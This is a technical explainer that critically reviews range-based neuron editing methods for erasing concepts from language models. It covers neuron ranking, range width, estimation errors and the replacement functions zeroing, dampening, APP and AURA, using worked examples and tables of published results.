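Suppose a neuron has three activation levels: low, middle and high. Sports articles are split evenly between the low and middle levels, and business articles between the middle and high levels. Each concept has an entropy of 1 bit, and their mixture, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.5 bits, so with two concepts the score is $\sqrt{0.5}/\sqrt{1} \approx 0.71$. The square root makes moderate separation look larger than it is, since the score is well above 0.5 even though half of each concept's activations are at a level shared with the other.

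Squaring the score reverses this and makes it easier to interpret. When the concepts are equally common, $D^2$ is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that disappears once we know the neuron's activation. In the example, this is 50%. A middle value leaves both concepts equally likely, while a low or high value identifies the concept.

Fereidouni and colleagues computed the score for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used the last layer of each. Two of the five datasets label individual words, by part of speech or by the type of name they belong to. The scores for the unmodified models are:

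| Model | Parts of speech | Names | AG News | Emotions | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama version) | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 |

Fereidouni and colleagues mainly use these as a baseline for sparse autoencoder features, which score higher.

For Gemma, the scores range from 0.31 to 0.41. Knowing the activation of a neuron with a score in this range removes 9% to 16% of the uncertainty about the concept. If there were two concepts and their activations followed Gaussians of equal width, the means would be about 0.75 to 1 standard deviation apart. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side of one mean would then contain at least 93% of the other concept's activations. Two concepts whose ranges only just touch would score about 0.99.

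Some of the measured separation may also be noise. Two finite samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and the square root magnifies small differences, turning a share of 1% into a score of 0.1. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the score would show how much of the 0.31 to 0.41 is due to chance.

The average hides large differences between neurons. In Fereidouni and colleagues' plots for Gemma, the AG News classes overlap completely on some neurons and are clearly separate on others. An edit can concentrate on the neurons that separate the classes well, so a layer with a low average can still have good ranges.

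Neuron 1621 is one of the neurons whose classes are clearly separable. Fereidouni and colleagues recorded its activation for six articles that each mix two topics. Each value stayed within the distribution of the article's own class but moved towards the class of its second topic. A business story about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract is at −12.18, close to a world news story about a hurricane at −12.35. Another business story, about shops selling poker sets, is at 0.52, close to a sports story about doping at 0.64. A range that covers both business stories therefore contains or comes very close to the hurricane story at one end and the doping story at the other. These examples show that even a neuron with well-separated classes can give nearly the same value to articles from different classes. They don't show how often this happens, because Fereidouni and colleagues picked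 the articles for their mixed topics.

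## Choosing neurons and computing a concept's range

The procedure Haider and colleagues use to find ranges needs a set of labelled texts and one run of the model over them. With the simplest way of ranking neurons it involves no training, and all their experiments ran on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. For a target concept $c$, the steps are:

1. Divide the labelled texts into those with the concept and those without it.
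2. Run the model on both groups, and store each text's hidden vector at one layer and one token position.
3. Score every neuron for its importance to the concept, and keep the fraction $p$ with the highest scores.
4. For each neuron $j$ in this selection, compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its activations on the texts with the concept.
5. Set the neuron's range to $[\mu_j - \tau\sigma_j,\ \mu_j + \tau\sigma_j]$, where $\tau$ is the range width.

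The edited model then changes a selected neuron's activation only if it falls within that neuron's range, and in most experiments it sets the activation to zero.

Steps 4 and 5 don't use the texts without the concept. These texts can affect the ranking in step 3, but the ranking that Haider and colleagues use most doesn't use them either. With that ranking, the procedure gives the same ranges for "sports" whether the activations for business articles are far from those for sports articles or in exactly the same place. It can't create or detect separation, so someone has to check for separation beforehand.

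### Data, layer and position

Haider and colleagues used existing labeled datasets for most experiments. For finer concepts, such as the pronoun "she" or a closing question mark, they collected 500 passages per concept and checked them by hand. They used 400 to rank neurons and compute ranges, and kept 100 for testing. Separate test passages matter because both the ranking and the ranges fit quirks of the passages used to compute them.

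They made their main edits at the penultimate layer. A late layer is a reasonable choice because the AG News classes barely separate in GPT-2's early layers.

Researchers usually record activations at the last token before the model's answer. By then, attention has gathered information from the whole text into one vector, so each text contributes one value per neuron. The alternative is to average over all the tokens in a text, but averages vary less than single values, so a range computed from them would be too narrow for an edit that acts on individual tokens.

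### Three ways to rank neurons

Haider and colleagues compared three scores for a neuron's importance:

- Magnitude is the neuron's average absolute activation on texts with the concept. The absolute value is there because strongly negative activations can carry information too.
- Probe weights come from a linear classifier (a "probe") that predicts the concept from the hidden vector. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, rank neurons by the absolute size of the weights the classifier learns.
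- Difference of means, from Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compares a neuron's average activations on different concepts and needs no classifier.

The formula that Haider and colleagues print for the third score is

$$r_j = \sum_{c,\,c'} |q_j(c) - q_j(c')|,$$

where $q_j(c)$ is neuron $j$'s average activation on concept $c$. Because the sum covers every pair of concepts, it produces one ranking for the whole dataset, whatever the target. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) has a version for a single concept, the gap between the neuron's average on that concept and its average on all the others. Haider and colleagues probably used something similar. If they had zeroed the same neurons for every emotion, the loss on the other five emotions when they targeted the first would have been about 43 percentage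 points, going by their own figures for each emotion. They report 10.

To compare the rankings, they zeroed the top 30% of neurons under each one for every input and measured the change in accuracy on the Emotions dataset, in percentage points:

| Model | Ranking | Target concept | Auxiliary concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Magnitude | −73.5 | −10.3 |
| GPT-2 | Probe weights | −5.2 | −1.8 |
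| GPT-2 | Difference of means | −52.4 | −8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Magnitude | −80.5 | −51.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe weights | −17.7 | −16.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | −75.1 | −75.1 |

Haider and colleagues chose to rank neurons by magnitude because this lowered target accuracy the most. On Llama, it was also the only ranking with a clear gap between target and auxiliary concepts.

The GPT-2 results favor magnitude less than the averages suggest, because the averages leave out the emotions with the largest and smallest changes. When all six emotions are included, the target concept loses 73 points and the auxiliary concepts lose 12 with magnitude, compared with 48 and 8 with difference of means. Both methods remove about six points from the target for every point lost on the auxiliary concepts. For one emotion, difference of means did better on both measures, lowering the target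 by 82 points instead of 59 and the auxiliary concepts by 10 instead of 30.

The number of neurons each edit zeroed is also in some doubt. The magnitude row for GPT-2 is almost identical to a row in the main results that Haider and colleagues label as 50% of neurons. If 50% is correct, magnitude had an unfair advantage. For Llama, both captions give 30%, but the auxiliary loss is 51 points in one table and 70 in the other.

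A more basic problem is that the test favours neurons with large absolute values. Zeroing a set of neurons $S$ moves the hidden vector by $\sqrt{\sum_{j \in S} h_j^2}$, so choosing the neurons with the largest absolute values makes close to the biggest change possible for that number of neurons. We expect a bigger change to break more answers, whether or not the neurons have much to do with the concept.

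Still, ranking neurons by magnitude makes some sense when the edit sets them to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.1 on sports articles and 5 on business articles. Difference of means ranks the neuron highly, and it may well help the model tell the two apart. But setting its activation to zero on a sports article changes almost nothing, because the activation was already close to zero.

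The weak result for probe weights probably has more to do with how classifiers work than with which neurons matter. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) explains that an L1 penalty, which increases with the total size of a classifier's weights, concentrates the weight on a few specialised neurons and pushes most weights to zero. If ten neurons carry the same signal, the classifier may need only one of them, and zeroing that one leaves the signal in the other nine. Haider and colleagues used an elastic penalty, which softens this effect by mixing L1 with a penalty that spreads weight more evenly. A neuron with large activations also needs only a small weight to influence the classifier, so unless the activations are first put on a common scale, the ranking tends to place neurons with small values higher, and removing those neurons moves the hidden vector least.

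Antverg and Belinkov found another flaw in the original probe ranking, which is that it takes the same number of neurons from each label when it combines several labels into one list. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, each label fills five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank ahead of five important ones. An edit with a single target avoids this problem.

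For pronouns, Haider and colleagues compared magnitude with difference of means again, on Llama with the top 20% of neurons. Magnitude reduced target accuracy by 79 points and auxiliary accuracy by 35, and raised perplexity by 8.94. Difference of means reduced target accuracy by 73 points and auxiliary accuracy by 24, and raised perplexity by only 2.03. I think this comparison is more informative than the earlier one because it includes damage to ordinary text. They used difference of means for all their word-level concepts after that.

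A range edit needs neurons on which concepts are far apart relative to their spread, and none of the three scores measures exactly that. A score based only on the difference between averages ranks a neuron whose averages differ by 3, with a standard deviation of 10, above one whose averages differ by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. But a range with $\tau = 2.5$ contains 98% of the other concept's activations on the first neuron and 7% on the second. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation would rank the second neuron higher.

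### Neurons that are large for every input

Another weakness of magnitude is that a neuron can have a large average activation on sports articles because its activation is large on all text. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies two such coordinates, 308 and 381, in the base version of BERT. Up to 95% of the tokens in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had abnormally large values at these coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports the same pattern in GPT2-Medium, a larger version of GPT-2, where the coordinates that stand out are the same for any text and at every token position. They stand out most at the first token.

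A ranking by magnitude will put such neurons near the top of every concept's list, and editing some of them can badly damage the model. *BERT Busters* reports that disabling two of these coordinates in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, led to implausible predictions, while disabling two random coordinates made almost no difference. The edit changed the network's parameters, so it went further than zeroing an activation at one layer. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier only if it has unusually large parameters across layers and does at least five times as much harm to accuracy when disabled.

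A range doesn't prevent this. If a neuron averages 200 on sports articles and 201 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 5 for both, the sports range of 187.5 to 212.5 includes nearly 99% of the business articles.

The risk depends on the model and the layer. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and are also very large in GPT-2 models, but they reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found that the outlying coordinates of BERT-large change from one layer to another, and that its final layer has none. Anyone using magnitude can check for the problem by averaging each neuron's activation on unrelated text at the layer they plan to edit.

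Neurons with large activations on all text could also explain much of the overlap between concepts' lists. On IMDB, the two lists of about 230 GPT-2 neurons overlap by 60%, twice what chance would produce. The overlap would be the same if both lists contained 119 such neurons and the rest of each list were random.

The overlap is greater for DBPedia-14. Each class's top 5% has about 38 neurons, so the 11 that Haider and colleagues found on all 14 lists make up more than a quarter of each. Random lists would almost never share even one neuron across 14 classes. These 11 neurons clearly have large activations whatever the class, but most of them also separate some classes. A neuron with a mean activation of 50 for companies and 60 for athletes, and a standard deviation of 1, would be an excellent candidate for a range edit.

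### How many neurons to keep

Haider and colleagues selected 50% of neurons for BERT and GPT-2, 30% for Llama, and 20% for the word-level concepts. They report that the models given extra training on each dataset could lose up to half their neurons with fairly little harm, and attribute this to many neurons carrying overlapping information. This redundancy is also a reason to select many neurons, since a small selection would leave copies of the same information in place.

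The drawback of selecting half a layer is that it includes lower-ranked neurons, which are worse choices. In GPT-2, the selection is 384 neurons and reaches the middle of the ranking, where the plots show more overlap between concepts. Selecting this many also weakens any claim to have located the concept, because knowing that "sports" involves half of a layer rules out very little.

Range masking is less sensitive than whole-neuron masking to the fraction of neurons chosen. On GPT-2, accuracy collapsed sharply when whole-neuron masking went beyond 50%, but declined smoothly up to 100% with range masking. Haider and colleagues conclude that range masking reduces the need to find the best fraction.

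### How wide to make the range

Haider and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.5, which covers 98.76% of a Gaussian distribution. To see how the width matters, they varied it on GPT-2 with AG News. The second column below shows how much of the target's distribution each range would cover if it were exactly Gaussian:

| $\tau$ | Target activations in range | Target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
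| 0.3 | 24% | 0.902 | 0.945 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 0.780 | 0.939 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 0.683 | 0.934 |
| 2.4 | 98% | 0.613 | 0.931 |
| 2.7 | 99% | 0.602 | 0.928 |
| 3.6 | 99.97% | 0.597 | 0.910 |
| 4.5 | over 99.99% | 0.597 | 0.880 |

Target accuracy falls until $\tau$ is about 2.4 and then levels off, because by then the range contains nearly all of the target's activations. Range masking then affects target texts the same way as whole-neuron masking. Widening the range further can only affect other texts, and auxiliary accuracy falls from 0.93 at $\tau = 2.7$ to 0.88 at $\tau = 4.5$. These figures make $\tau = 2.5$ a sensible choice.

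Accuracy understates the harm to auxiliary predictions, though, because GPT-2 becomes less sure of the correct labels well before it starts to get them wrong. Between 0.3 and 2.4, auxiliary accuracy falls by 1.4 points, but the average probability GPT-2 gives the correct auxiliary label falls by 5.1 points, from 0.936 to 0.885.

The sweep also doesn't match the main results. In the sweep, target accuracy levels off near 0.60 and auxiliary accuracy is 0.93. The main AG News experiment, with $\tau = 2.5$ and half the neurons, gives a target accuracy of about 0.10 and an auxiliary accuracy of 0.88. The sweep probably used far fewer neurons, although Haider and colleagues don't give the fraction. The best range width for a small selection of neurons may not be the best for half a layer.

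We can work out directly what a wide range costs. Suppose two concepts have Gaussian distributions with equal spread, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The share of the second concept's activations inside the first concept's range is

$$\Phi(\tau - d) - \Phi(-\tau - d),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian below $x$. For two widths this gives:

| Distance between means ($d$) | In range at $\tau = 2.5$ | In range at $\tau = 1$ |
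|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 98.8% | 68% |
| 1 | 93% | 48% |
| 2 | 69% | 16% |
| 3 | 31% | 2% |
| 4 | 7% | 0.1% |

At $\tau = 2.5$, a concept whose mean activation is one standard deviation from the target's gets almost no protection. If all 384 selected neurons in GPT-2 had this separation, an average of 379 would be zeroed on a target text and 358 on a text from the other concept. At $\tau = 1$, the averages would be 262 and 183. The narrower range distinguishes the concepts much better, but it leaves about a third of the neurons unchanged on target texts.

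One way around this is to narrow the range and edit more neurons. In a separate test on Llama with AG News, Haider and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 and applied ranges to every neuron, so they didn't need to rank them. On average, target accuracy fell by 93 points and auxiliary accuracy by 30. In their main experiment, with $\tau = 2.5$ and 30% of neurons, the losses were 93.5 and 48 points. The layer was probably different too, which makes the comparison less reliable, but it suggests that 2.5 is wider than necessary.

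When two concepts' activations have unequal spreads, editing the wider one harms the narrower one more than the reverse. Suppose concept A has a standard deviation of 2, concept B has a standard deviation of 0.5, and their means are 3 apart. At $\tau = 2.5$, A's range extends 5 on each side of its mean and contains practically all of B's activations. B's range extends only 1.25 on each side and contains 17% of A's.

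A symmetrical range also separates two concepts less well than a single cut-off when the competing concept is on one side. With equal spreads and means two standard deviations apart, a range with $\tau = 1$ contains 68% of the target and 16% of the other concept. A cut-off halfway between the means catches 84% of the target and the same 16% of the other concept. Finding that cut-off requires the other concept's mean, which the procedure never uses. The cut-off would also catch anything else on the far side of the target, so its advantage shrinks as the number of concepts grows.

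### Errors in the estimates

The simplest way to check a range is to measure what fraction of activations from new texts with the target concept falls inside it. At $\tau = 2.5$, this fraction should be close to 99%.

With few samples, the estimated edges of the range are inaccurate. For a Gaussian and $\tau = 2.5$, the typical error in each edge is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of texts. That is a tenth of a standard deviation with the 400 texts used for pronouns, and nearly half of one with 20 texts. Small samples affect the ranking of neurons more, because with 20 texts per concept, the largest difference of means among 768 independently varying neurons would be about one standard deviation by chance alone. When the ranking is unreliable in this way, two halves of the data produce different lists of top neurons.

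Skewed activations put the range in the wrong place even with plenty of data. For example, an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1 starts at 0 and has a long tail to the right, but its range at $\tau = 2.5$ runs from −1.5 to 3.5. The part of the range below 0 contains no target activations but may contain those of other concepts, and the 3% of target activations outside the range are all above it. When activations are skewed, nearly all the misses on new texts are on one side of the range.

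A single extreme value can distort the range more. If 99 activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one more is at 30, the standard deviation of all 100 is about 3.1 and the range becomes three times as wide. Almost all activations on new texts then fall inside the range, so the count looks excellent. The fault appears only in a plot or in extra harm to other concepts. Computing the range from percentiles would avoid it.

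The sample of texts can also be skewed. Llama's ranges come only from texts it labelled correctly. Running the same count on texts it labelled incorrectly would show how badly the ranges fit them.

The last error is computing ranges at one token position and applying them at every position. A neuron's mean activation may differ between the middle of a sentence and the final token, and the outlying coordinates are even more extreme at the first token. The edit can then miss the concept in running text, so the model no longer outputs the label "sports" but writes about football as well as before. The edit can also affect unrelated words whose activations happen to lie in the range, which raises perplexity. Counting how often the activations of ordinary tokens fall inside the ranges would reveal the second problem before anyone edits the model.

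## Changing activations that fall inside the range

A range only settles which activations to change. The new value comes from a separate function, $\phi$. With the target's mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and range width $\tau$ as before, the edit is

$$\tilde h = \begin{cases} \phi(h) & \text{if } |h - \mu| \le \tau\sigma, \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Haider and colleagues allow $\phi$ to be any function. Besides range masking, where $\phi(h) = 0$, they tried three alternatives, and Fereidouni and colleagues later added a fourth.

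To compare the five edits, suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on sports articles, the target, and 3.5 on business articles. Both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. At $\tau = 2.5$, the sports range runs from 0.75 to 3.25 and contains 31% of the business activations. Both 2.5 and 3.0 fall in this range, but 2.5 is more typical of sports and 3.0 is more typical of business.

### Zeroing, scaling and replacing

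Zeroing sets both values to 0. Haider and colleagues chose it so that they could compare ranges directly with whole neurons. They accept that zeros distort a model's activations, but argue that zeroing only within a range limits the distortion to a narrow part of the neuron's scale. This helps little on target texts, where nearly all of the neuron's activations fall within that range.

Constant dampening uses $\phi(h) = \alpha h$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two values become 1.25 and 1.5. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Whispering Experts* to make language models produce less toxic text. In MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing a small number of toxicity-related neurons reduced toxicity slightly. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, toxicity began to rise again and the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Halving the activations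 instead let them edit up to about 4,000 neurons and reduce toxicity further. They conjecture that dampened neurons still pass on contextual signals that the rest of the network needs.

Halving activations can also have less effect than it seems to. Transformers rescale the hidden vector to a standard size before it reaches the output layer, so halving every neuron just before this rescaling would change nothing. Halving only some of them changes the values the output layer receives from all of them. For example, suppose an edit halves the 30% of neurons with the largest absolute values, and these hold 80% of the vector's squared length, which is about what we'd expect. After rescaling, the edited neurons are at 79% of their original values, and the others have grown by 58%. Zeroing the same neurons would more than double the others.

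Mean replacement sets $\phi(h) = m$, where $m$ is the neuron's average activation on Wikipedia text. If that average is 2.8 in the example, both values become 2.8. The aim is to replace evidence of the target with a value that is normal for the neuron. Haider and colleagues credit the method to earlier work by Suau and co-authors, who used a different mean for the opposite purpose. They set neurons to their average peak activation on texts containing a concept, which made the model write about that concept.

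A value that is ordinary for the neuron may also be typical of the target concept. If the Wikipedia average were 2.1, mean replacement would barely change the activations for most sports articles, and it would move a business article's activation from 3.0 to 2.1, a value typical of sports articles.

### Dampening by distance from the mean

Haider and colleagues object that constant dampening and mean replacement treat every value in the range alike. Their adaptive dampening multiplies each activation by a factor that depends on its distance from the target's mean:

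$$\phi(h) = \beta\,\frac{|h - \mu|}{\tau\sigma}\,h.$$

At the mean the factor is 0, so the activation becomes 0. At either edge of the range the factor is $\beta$, which is set to 0.5 for every neuron. In the example, an activation of 2.5 is 0.5 from the mean and the edge is 1.25 from the mean, so the factor is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and the new value is 0.5. For an activation of 3.0, the factor is 0.4 and the new value is 1.2.

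The description of the method is slightly confusing because it has suppression increasing with distance from the mean, which contradicts the formula. There, the share of the activation that survives increases with distance, so suppression is weakest at the edges of the range.

The design is based on values near the edges being less typical of the target and more likely to belong to something else. But the formula doesn't take other concepts into account. It treats activations of 1.0 and 3.0 the same because both are two standard deviations from the sports mean, although almost no business articles have activations near 1.0 and many have activations near 3.0.

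Haider and colleagues give the factor for constant dampening as 0.5 in their text and 0.125 in the caption to the results. The correct value is probably 0.125, because constant dampening performed much like adaptive dampening. For a Gaussian target, adaptive dampening with $\beta = 0.5$ keeps on average about 15% of an activation that falls in the range, which is close to 0.125 and far from 0.5. On Llama-3.2-3B with DBPedia-14, the two edits reduced accuracy on the target class by almost the same amount, between 69 and 70 percentage points on average, and their results were close for most individual classes. This evidence is not conclusive, since accuracy need not fall in proportion to the share of the activation removed. If 0.125 is correct, the published comparison is between two edits of similar strength and doesn't show how halving the activations would perform.

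### Scaling by the probability of the target

Fereidouni and colleagues bring the other concepts into the formula. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates the probability that an activation came from the target and removes that share of it. If $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the neuron's activation distributions for the $k$ concepts in the dataset, and concept $i$ is the target, then

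$$\pi_i(h) = \frac{f_i(h)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} f_m(h)}, \qquad \phi(h) = \left[1 - \pi_i(h)\right] h.$$

With two Gaussians of equal width, the probability has a simple form. In the example it is

$$\pi(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6(h - 2.75)}},$$

where 2.75 is the midpoint between the two means. At 2.5 the probability of sports is 0.82, so APP keeps 18% of the activation and the new value is about 0.46. At 3.0 the probability is 0.18 and the new value is about 2.45.

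The table shows what each edit does at four points in the range:

| Edit | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halving | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Mean replacement (mean of 2.8) | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Adaptive dampening ($\beta = 0.5$) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| APP | 0.02 | 0.46 | 2.45 | 3.00 |

We can also average over the two distributions to find how much of a typical activation each scaling edit removes, counting activations outside the range as unchanged:

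| Edit | Removed from sports | Removed from business |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 99% | 31% |
| Halving | 49% | 15% |
| Adaptive dampening | 84% | 19% |
| APP | 90% | 9% |

Halving removes half as much as zeroing from both concepts, so it is no more selective. Adaptive dampening is slightly more selective, and APP is much more selective because it is the only one of the four methods that uses the position of the business articles.

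APP doesn't need a ranking of neurons, and Fereidouni and colleagues apply it to every neuron in the layer. If all $k$ concepts have the same distribution on a neuron, the target's probability is $1/k$ at every value. With the 14 classes of DBPedia, APP removes only 7% of the activation on such a neuron, whereas range masking would zero nearly all of the neuron's activations for every class.

### What APP has to assume

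The formula gives every concept the same prior probability, which is the probability before we look at the activation. This suits a dataset with equally many texts per class, but in ordinary use the target may be rare. If only 1% of articles were about sports and the rest were about business, a value of 2.0 would come from a sports article about 48% of the time, compared with 99% under equal priors. APP would then reduce the activation to about 1.05 instead of 0.02. Using equal priors for a rare target therefore reduces activations from other texts too much.

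Equal priors also make the result depend on how finely the other concepts are divided. Suppose we split the business class into four classes, such as banking and retail, each with the same distribution as the original. The new value at 2.5 rises from 0.46 to 1.18, although neither the neuron nor the articles have changed. Weighting each class by how common it is would fix this.

A related problem is that APP's probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed concepts. If a recipe activates the neuron at 1.0, APP attributes the value to sports with near certainty because business is the only other concept on the list. It then removes the whole activation. APP protects only the concepts for which someone has supplied labelled examples. Adding a broad sample of ordinary text as another class would protect more of what the model does, provided that class had a realistic prior.

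APP also needs a full distribution for each concept rather than only a mean and a standard deviation. Fereidouni and colleagues divide each distribution into 2,048 bins of equal width and estimate the density at a new activation by smoothing over the bins. For AG News, this takes about 15 times fewer comparisons than using every stored activation. They acknowledge that more bins would improve the estimates but require more computation. The bins still take a lot of storage. A layer of 768 neurons with four concepts would need about 6.3 million bin counts, while range masking on the same layer needs 1,536 numbers. If the distributions are close to Gaussian, the formula could use means and standard deviations instead, though it would be less accurate where the activations are skewed.

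APP is a range edit because it changes activations only within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean. It leaves activations outside that range alone because the estimates are least reliable where there are few examples.

### AURA and its single factor per neuron

Suau and colleagues also proposed a method that uses the competing texts but has no range. AURA, short for AUROC adaptation, gives each neuron one factor and applies it to every activation. To find the factors for toxicity, they ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences and took each neuron's highest value in each sentence. From these they computed the neuron's AUROC, $A$, which is above 0.5 if toxic sentences tend to have higher values than non-toxic ones. The factor is

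$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 2(1 - A) & \text{if } A > 0.5, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A neuron that separates the two groups perfectly gets a factor of 0. One with an AUROC of 0.75 gets 0.5, and one that does no better than chance is unchanged. AURA does not require choosing the number of neurons or the strength of the edit. It reduced toxicity more than zeroing on five of the seven models for which Suau and colleagues report both methods, but zeroing did better on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

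AURA is also easier to install than a range edit. Its neurons are outputs of linear layers outside the attention blocks, so multiplying a neuron's row of weights and its bias by $\alpha$ makes the edit permanent. A range edit has to compare each selected activation with its range every time the model runs.

In the sports example, AURA would leave the neuron unchanged. Sports articles have lower values than business articles, so $A$ is about 0.02 and the factor is 1, even though the neuron separates the classes well. If business were the target instead, $A$ would be about 0.98 and the factor about 0.03. The edit would then remove nearly all of the neuron's activation on business articles, but because the same factor applies to all of the neuron's activations, it would also reduce a typical sports value from 2.0 to 0.07.

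Detecting toxic text is also different from producing it, and the AUROC measures only detection. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik et al., 2025) argues that earlier neuron-based methods confuse the two. Suau and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that dampening random sets of neurons hardly changed toxicity, so the neurons they selected do affect what the model writes, at least as a group. This doesn't show that every neuron with a high AUROC contributes. The objection applies to range edits too, since a range shows where activations fall when a concept is present, not how the model uses them.

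### Jumps at the edge of the range

Under range masking, an activation of 3.24 becomes 0 while an activation of 3.26 stays the same. Two business articles that differ by a few words can fall on opposite sides of this edge. Few sports articles have activations near the edge, but many business articles do, because it is only half a standard deviation below the business mean. Most of the articles treated inconsistently are therefore about business, the competing concept.

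Halving and adaptive dampening with $\beta = 0.5$ both reduce the jump to about 1.6. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would remove the jump, because activations at the edge would keep their full value. But the edit would be weaker, keeping about 31% of a typical target activation instead of 15%.

APP has a jump of only 0.15 at the upper edge, where most activations belong to business articles. There are no competing articles at the lower edge, so an activation just above 0.75 falls almost to 0. This drop matters less for the listed concepts, but it affects any other text with activations there.

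A single jump is unlikely to change an answer when an edit covers hundreds of neurons, because a small change in wording will move only a few of them across the edge of their ranges. Comparing the edited model's answers on paraphrases of the same article would show whether the jumps affect its answers.

### When zero favours the target

All the scaling edits, including APP, move activations towards zero. This removes evidence of the target only if zero isn't itself evidence of the target, and in the example it may be. Suppose the output layer treats low values of this neuron as evidence of sports, in proportion to how far they are below the midpoint of 2.75. Using the same slope as in the APP formula, the evidence for sports is $6(2.75 - h)$. For a typical sports article with an activation of 2.0, zeroing the neuron raises this evidence from 4.5 to 16.5.

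The neutral value here is 2.75. Mean replacement, at 2.8, is very close to it, while APP changes an activation of 2.5 to 0.46, which moves it away from neutral. If the two concepts swapped places, with sports at 3.5 and business at 2.0, zeroing would push sports articles far towards business. This would count as successful erasure because any change of answer passes the test, but the edit would have added evidence of business as well as removing evidence of sports.

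Something like this may have happened in GPT-2. When Haider and colleagues used range masking in the seventh layer to suppress one of six emotions, accuracy on that emotion rose by 10 percentage points, while accuracy on the other five fell by an average of 55 points. The edited model probably labelled many texts about other emotions with the target emotion. Five more layers process the edited output, so the cause may be more complicated than a single push towards the target. Edits in the last layer lowered accuracy on all six emotions.

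Zero is also a poor choice for neurons with large activations on all text. If a neuron has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 5, zeroing it moves it 40 standard deviations, to a value that later layers have probably never received. Setting it to its ordinary mean would be a much smaller change. But the ordinary mean isn't always safer, since replacing whole neurons with their means raised Llama's perplexity more than zeroing them did. Before choosing either value, one could set each selected neuron to it, one neuron at a time, and check that the model's probability for the target label goes down.

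## How well range edits remove one concept and spare the others

When ranges extend 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean, range masking and whole-neuron masking should remove almost the same amount from the target concept. Any advantage of range masking must therefore appear on the auxiliary concepts, where it leaves some neurons unmasked.

Haider and colleagues tested range edits on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B with five datasets: AG News, Emotions, DBPedia-14, IMDB and SST2. They took each class in turn as the target and ranked the neurons of one late layer by magnitude. They edited the top 50% in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama, then measured accuracy on the target class and average accuracy on the others.

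### News, emotions and encyclopaedia entries

For the three datasets with more than two classes, the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, are:

| Model | Dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Auxiliary, whole neuron | Auxiliary, range | Auxiliary points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 | 0.1 |
| BERT | Emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 | 0.1 |
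| BERT | DBPedia-14 | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | AG News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 | 13.9 |
| Llama | AG News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama | Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 | 24.9 |

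The target losses of the two edits never differ by more than three points, as expected. The last column is the difference between the two auxiliary columns. In the first version of their paper, Haider and colleagues claim that ranges reduce unintended interference by up to 25 percentage points. This matches the largest value in the last column, 24.9 for Llama on DBPedia-14.

The best result is for GPT-2 on DBPedia-14, where range masking lowers accuracy by 78 points on the target class and by an average of 1.5 points on the other 13 classes. Whole-neuron masking lowers accuracy on those 13 classes ten times as much.

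Range masking preserves more points of accuracy over whole-neuron masking in Llama than in GPT-2, but only because whole-neuron masking damages Llama so much. Even with range masking, it's hard to say that Llama's other concepts are spared. On DBPedia-14, Llama classifies 34% of auxiliary texts correctly under range masking and 9% under whole-neuron masking, where random guessing among the 14 labels would give 7%. On Emotions, it gets 23% right under range masking, compared with 17% for random guessing.

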